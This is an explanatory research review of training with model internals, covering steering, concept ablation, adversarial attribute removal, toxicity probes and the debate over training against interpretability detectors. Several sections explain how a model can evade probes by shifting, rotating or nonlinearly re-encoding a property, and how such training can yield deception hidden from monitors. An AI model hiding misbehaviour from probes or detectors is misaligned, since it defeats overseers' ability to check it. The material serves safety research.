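Preventative steering adds a vector to the model's activations instead of adding a term to the loss. This persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when its responses show a trait, such as flattery, and when they don't. The developer adds a multiple of the vector while fine-tuning on data that might teach the trait, and stops adding it afterwards.

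Adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning to express it more strongly. Suppose the model's component along the trait's vector is 3, and a component of 5 would fit the new data best. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the component to 5. If the developer adds 2 during training, the later layers already receive 5, so there is no gradient to raise the model's own component. It is still 3 when the developer stops adding the 2. Adding 4 would give the later layers 7, and training would lower the model's own component to 1, below where it started.

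The same arithmetic may help explain why the refusal direction that Bhalla and colleagues added during training had less influence afterwards. They suspect that the model learned to bypass the edit, but adding the direction also weakens the gradient that would have taught the model to produce it itself. If this second explanation is right, subtracting the direction while training on refusals should work better than adding it.

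Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction from the activations while the model trains. Each forward pass applies the same projection as erasure, h′ = h − v(v·h) for a direction v of length 1. If g is the gradient of the task loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to h is g − v(v·g), which has no component along v. With two activations and v = (1, 0), the gradient with respect to the first activation is therefore zero. The penalty at the start of this section moved the first activation towards zero, whereas ablation only stops the task loss from acting on it directly. The activation can still drift during training, because the weights in earlier layers affect both activations. It is available again after training, when the projection is no longer applied.

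Steering and ablation add only a few operations per token, so a baseline trained for the same number of steps uses practically the same compute.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by one of the researchers behind concept ablation fine-tuning, explains when such an edit should succeed. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to fit the data. If the data can be fitted only by learning the unwanted trait, the model will probably learn it despite the edit. If the data can be fitted another way, the edit only has to make the trait harder to learn than the alternative. For example, a model trained on bad answers about one narrow subject could learn to give bad answers only on that subject, or it could become harmful in general. The post concludes from the evidence that the approach "seems to somewhat work".

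## Training against a probe and checking what changed

A representation loss can be used to make a property harder to decode, often for the sake of fairness. For example, a company that screens job applications may not want its decisions to depend on gender, but the wording of an application can reveal gender even when the applicant doesn't state it. Erasure removes such information from a trained network, while adversarial removal tries to keep the network from encoding it during training.

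### An adversary in the training loop

An encoder turns a text into a representation h, and a classifier predicts the task label from h. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the same h. It is a probe that trains at the same time as the network. The adversary's weights move to lower its own loss, L_adv, while the encoder and the task classifier move to lower

L_task − λ L_adv.

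The usual implementation puts a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer leaves the activations unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. If raising an activation would lower the adversary's loss, the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to reduce that activation.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on Twitter messages. One task was to predict whether a message had contained positive or negative emojis, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the message writer's race, gender and age, each with two equally common values. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary.

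| Task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy, no adversary | After adversarial training | Task accuracy, no adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The new classifiers did better than chance, even though the adversary's accuracy on the same data had finished within 4 points of chance (50%) in every case. Adversarial training removed 59% of the excess over chance for race in the sentiment task, but only 16% for gender.

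A likely reason for the gap is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. The encoder only has to prevent the adversary's current weights from working, whereas a new classifier can train for as long as it needs on a fixed representation. Overfitting cannot explain the gap, because when Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on 90% of the original training data for the sentiment task, the classifiers predicted race with 62.2% accuracy on the rest.

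Training with larger adversaries, larger values of λ or several adversaries at once never removed the information completely, and no setting was best for every attribute. In the sentiment task, five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but accuracy on the task itself fell to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task at all. Some changes made an attribute easier to decode. For example, age was slightly easier to decode after training with an adversary of 5,000 hidden units than after training with no adversary.

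### Whether the leftover information is real

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the new classifiers had found. They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the classifiers on text by authors outside the training data, then on other collections of text.

After adversarial training, classifiers predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% accuracy for new authors from the same collection. On other collections, accuracy was mostly close to 50%. Without an adversary, accuracy also fell on other collections, from 67.9% to about 51% or less for age. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had relied on correlations peculiar to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new data.

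That is a good reason to test a new probe on new authors and sources, but the conclusion is too strong. A classifier trained on tweets can fail on blogs even if the blog representations contain the attribute in another form. Training a classifier on the blogs would have tested this. The age classifier was also an exception, scoring 55.1% on blogs after adversarial training, higher than on tweets. The study also left out race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had reported 59.7% on 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training.

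### Scrubbing with a different loss

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, put a small extra network, the scrubber, between a BERT encoder and the two classifiers. Their loss is

L_task − λ₁H + λ₂δ,

where H is the entropy of the adversary's predicted probabilities and δ is approximately the probability that it gives the correct class. The entropy term rewards a representation that leaves the adversary's probabilities evenly split.

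The table gives F1 scores for newly trained probes. F1 combines two error rates, and guessing scores 50 here.

| Attribute | Ordinary fine-tuning | Scrubbed model, before the scrubber | Scrubbed model, after the scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 81.7 | 69.7 | 58.2 |
| Gender | 68.6 | 62.3 | 48.6 |
| Age | 59.0 | 62.4 | 50.5 |

The scrubber reduced decoding accuracy for gender and age to about chance, with almost no drop in performance on the mention task. Race stayed decodable, and the F1 score for sentiment fell from 76.9 to 72.9. All three attributes were still decodable one stage earlier, so the result applies only to the representation that the loss acted on.

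The δ term is lowest when the adversary gives the correct class a probability of 0. This is a flaw when an attribute has two values, because the adversary is then confidently predicting the other value, and reversing its answers would recover the attribute perfectly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues saw this happen and used δ only on a dataset with three classes. Subtracting L_adv carries the same risk, because cross-entropy is highest for confident wrong answers. An entropy term avoids this risk by favouring 50–50 predictions.

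They also measured codelength, which rose from 268 to 314 for gender. The increase is weak evidence that scrubbing made the attribute harder to extract, because both numbers are suspiciously large. With two equally common values, the 160,000 training labels would take about 160 kilobits to send without any probe. If the codelengths are in kilobits, as Voita and Titov's were, the probe did worse than guessing in both cases. An overconfident probe could produce codes this long.

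### When an unreadable attribute still affects the output

Even when a perfect adversary is only 50% accurate, the classifier may still use the attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that adversarial training can fail in this way in a simplified linear network when the attribute correlates with the task label.

For example, suppose a classifier has to tell lawyers from teachers, and male lawyers, female lawyers, male teachers and female teachers are equally common. The profession feature is positive for lawyers and negative for teachers. The gender feature is 1 for women and −1 for men. The next layer can pass on only one number.

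| Person | Profession feature | Gender feature | Profession alone | (Profession + gender)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female lawyer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male teacher | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Male lawyer | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Female teacher | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both numbers identify the profession perfectly. Every person is at least 1.41 from the boundary at 0 on the mixed number, compared with 1 on profession alone, so training that favours a wide margin will select the mixed number. No adversary can decode gender from it, because each value belongs equally often to a woman and a man. But the classifier still uses gender, since changing the female lawyer's gender feature from 1 to −1 moves her score from 1.41 to 0.

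Kumar, Tan and Sharma also ran experiments on natural language inference, sentiment and tweets. On most datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted feature in the representation as ordinary training did.

### What a silent probe can mean

A network can evade a frozen probe more easily than an adversary that trains alongside it. Suppose a network stores an attribute as (1, 0) for one class and (−1, 0) for the other, and a probe reads the first activation. During training against this probe, the network changes these to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now gives both classes a score of 0, but a new probe that reads the second activation separates them perfectly. This change is a rotation, so the outputs stay the same if the next layer's weights change to match, and the linear CKA between the two representations is 1.

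Rotation is one of several changes that can stop a probe from working. In the table, the old probe predicts the first class when the first activation is above 0. Both new probes are trained on the changed representation.

| Change | First class | Second class | Old probe's accuracy (%) | Old probe's AUROC | New linear probe's AUROC | New nonlinear probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
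| Shift | (−4, 0) | (−6, 0) | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear code | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last change removes the attribute. Four different changes bring the old probe's accuracy to 50%, so its accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

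### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used linear probes to detect toxicity in a language model's responses. They prompted a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training to respond to toxic online comments. The probes took as input the average activation at layer 20 over the tokens of a response. They trained each probe on 500 responses that a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

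The first method was DPO on response pairs chosen by probe score. The original model generated five responses to each comment. The one with the lowest probe score became the preferred response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. A comparison run used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

The second method was ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments with a penalty,

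L = L_text + λ p(h),

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the text and p(h) is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe. The aim was to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

In the results table, "held-back" probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes were fitted to the trained model's activations. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the test comments.

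| Training | Toxic responses (%) | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-back probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

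DPO lowered toxicity whichever method chose the pairs. The effect of the penalty is much less certain. Wehner and Fritz used one random seed and 100 test comments, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 4,000 comments per model. Increasing λ from 1 to 1,000 did not steadily reduce toxicity either.

The form of the penalty may partly explain this. For a linear probe with weights w, the gradient of p(h) is p(1 − p)w. This is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so the penalty's gradient is weak when the probe is most certain that the text is toxic.

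Wehner and Fritz were surprised that toxicity stayed easier to detect after DPO with probes than after DPO with the text classifier. They suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that the probes use. This explanation is doubtful, because in both versions the DPO loss depends only on the text of the responses and the probabilities that the model gives them. The probe chose the pairs once, from the original model's activations, so the new model could not lower its loss by changing its activations to evade the probe. The model trained with the text classifier also produced the fewest toxic responses, and these may simply have been the hardest to recognise. If the AUROC of 0.770 comes from the same 100 comments, it is based on about 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of about 0.09.

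Fine-tuning with the penalty is a better test of evasion, because gradients passed through the probe. The AUROC of the probe used in training fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a new probe scored 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered every response's score but mostly preserved their order, as in the "shift" row above. The new probe's score is encouraging for anyone who can train one, although a penalty that barely changed the behaviour may also have put little pressure on the representation.

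### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Toxicity is visible in the output, so developers can check for it without a probe. The dispute is mostly about properties such as deception, which may not be visible in a model's output. According to Wehner and Fritz, earlier work found that some models trained against a detector kept the behaviour, but the detector no longer picked it up.

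Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two arguments against such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025 because it makes the tool that would reveal misbehaviour unreliable. Byrnes agrees with both about straightforward uses of this training in language models.

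Suppose that 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector flags nine of them and no honest ones. If a developer discards the flagged models, 91 remain, one of which is deceptive. The rate of deception has fallen from 10% to about 1%, but the detector can't detect the remaining deceptive model. Training against the detector with gradient descent could be worse than discarding flagged models, because it can also create new hidden deception.

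*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying the approach. All training rewards an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and the post argues that there is no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Its point that training takes the easiest path applies to penalties as well as to edits during fine-tuning. Suppose a model could reach a loss of 0.10 with unwanted behaviour that a probe detects, 0.15 with the same behaviour hidden from the probe, and 0.12 with the wanted behaviour. A penalty of 0.1 on detected behaviour raises the first loss to 0.20, so the wanted behaviour then has the lowest loss. A probe that is easy to evade can therefore still work, but if the wanted behaviour had a loss of 0.18, the hidden behaviour would have the lowest loss instead.

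Real gradient descent doesn't compare finished solutions like this, but the result still depends mainly on whether the wanted behaviour is easier to learn than the hidden one. This may well differ between tasks. A model might learn to avoid flattery easily, but if it can complete a task only by cheating, it has no easy honest alternative.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers can keep enough tools out of training to check the model afterwards. The post argues that if linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes, probes for other concepts, or activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) might still work. A commenter replies that after training on outputs, a developer can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but after training on the activations, there is no deeper level left to check. The commenter also expects companies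 to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour. The post answers that other researchers could test for this, and points out that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to serve as a final check.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Developers can keep the probe frozen during training or retrain it regularly, for example every 100 steps. The post predicts that retraining will work better, because the model can no longer evade the probe by representing the property along another direction. It also presents retraining as more worrying, because it pressures the model to make the property unreadable to any probe of that kind. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably still train a new probe to read the property.

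A regularly retrained probe is essentially an adversary, so Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with adversarial training are relevant here. New classifiers did worse after adversarial training in all four of their comparisons. When Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned a model against one frozen probe, new probes did no worse than in the run without a penalty. These results agree with the post, but the studies used very different models and properties. A fair comparison would train copies of the same model, one against a frozen probe and one against a regularly retrained probe, until the unwanted behaviour had fallen by the same amount in each, and then fit new probes.

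One commenter proposes recomputing the probe at every training step from examples of honest and dishonest text, and letting the gradient pass through that computation. Rotating the representation would then not evade the probe, because the probe would rotate with it. The commenter acknowledges that a linear probe would still miss the nonlinear code in the table.

Researchers also disagree about using the probe's score only as a reward in reinforcement learning, without passing gradients through the probe. The post describes this as less worrying, but another commenter thinks it is worse because a model might learn to avoid many probes at once, whereas gradients through one probe would mostly teach it to avoid that probe. Neither offers an experiment that settles this.

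### Keeping the detector out of the model's reach

Byrnes allows for an exception, based on the human brain. People can feel bad just because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so a belief can trigger a reward signal. In Byrnes's account, this signal changes what people want but doesn't directly change the beliefs that trigger it. A detector could similarly read one part of a system while its reward updated only another part. This design removes the direct pressure to create hidden plans, but Byrnes later added a correction that the reward will still reinforce a deceptive plan if the system happens to find one that the detector misses.

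In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. One set of probes found likely errors in a response, the model kept, withdrew or corrected each claim, and other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that the probes scored too highly.

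The complete system, which generated 32 candidate corrections and kept the best, had a reported 58% reduction in factual errors. Of this, 10 points came from the model making fewer errors initially, 35 from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections resolving errors. Without the training, the original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections had a reduction of roughly 31%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes while the model was writing, which doesn't require training against them.

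### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Critics would need experiments in which training against a detector leaves the behaviour in place, but tools held out of training can no longer detect it. They would also need a comparison run to show that ordinary training weakens those tools less. This comparison matters because probes scored lowest on the text classifier's DPO run, which didn't use a probe in training.

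Supporters of training against a probe would need to show that it works on behaviours that outputs don't reveal. One way to test this is to plant a known behaviour in a model, so that experimenters can tell whether training has removed it. Training against the probe should remove the behaviour, and tools not used in training should still detect any cases that remain. The method should also do better than training on outputs alone. Wehner and Fritz's probes did not do better for toxicity, though Wehner and Fritz had not expected them to.

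### How to check a trained model

1. **Measure behaviour on new data.** The test should include new authors, topics and styles, and cases that the probe used in training got wrong. If the probe's score has improved but the behaviour hasn't, training has changed only the measurement. If the behaviour improves only on familiar inputs, the model has learned something narrower than intended.
2. **Train new probes from scratch.** Fit both linear and nonlinear probes at several layers, with random-label controls, and test them on sources that played no part in training. Report the old probe's AUROC as well as its accuracy, since a high AUROC with low accuracy points to a shift.
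3. **Intervene on the property.** Change it in the input or the representation, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the outputs. A change in the output suggests that the model still uses the property, even if every probe is at chance, as with the female lawyer. An unchanged output needs the same checks here as after erasure.
4. **Repeat the training without the extra loss.** Use the same data, number of steps and several random seeds. If new probes do equally badly in both runs, the extra loss did not cause the problem. In the toxicity study, 35% looks like a failure next to the original model's 22%, and like a possible small success next to the 38% from fine-tuning without the penalty.
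5. **Use measures that never influenced training.** *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used a linear probe during training to detect whether a planted hint had affected an answer, and kept a separate behavioural measure as an independent check. If only the measure used in training improves, the gain is probably an artefact. A measure also stops being independent once researchers use it to choose λ or to decide when to stop.

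A new probe can show that the information is still there, but not whether the old representation has survived, because it learns from labelled examples of the property in its changed form. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test on an artificial grammar. The researchers fine-tune a network on text that no longer uses certain grammatical rules, then train a linear probe only on cases with the remaining rules and test it on cases with the deleted ones. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents the deleted cases in the same way as the others.

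The results for behaviour and for new probes have to be read together.

| Behaviour on new data | New probes | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Still detect the property | The model represents the property but acts on it less |
| Improved | Fail | The model has lost the property, or encodes it in a form that these probes cannot read |
| Unchanged | Still detect the property | The loss had little effect, or moved the property away from the old probe |
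| Unchanged | Fail | The behaviour continues without a signal that these probes can find |

The first result is a success for toxicity, because a model may need to recognise toxic text to avoid writing it. For a protected attribute it is only a partial success, because anyone with access to the representation could still recover the attribute. Critics fear the last result most. If it doesn't also appear in the comparison run, the developer should discard the model and return to a version from before the extra loss was added.
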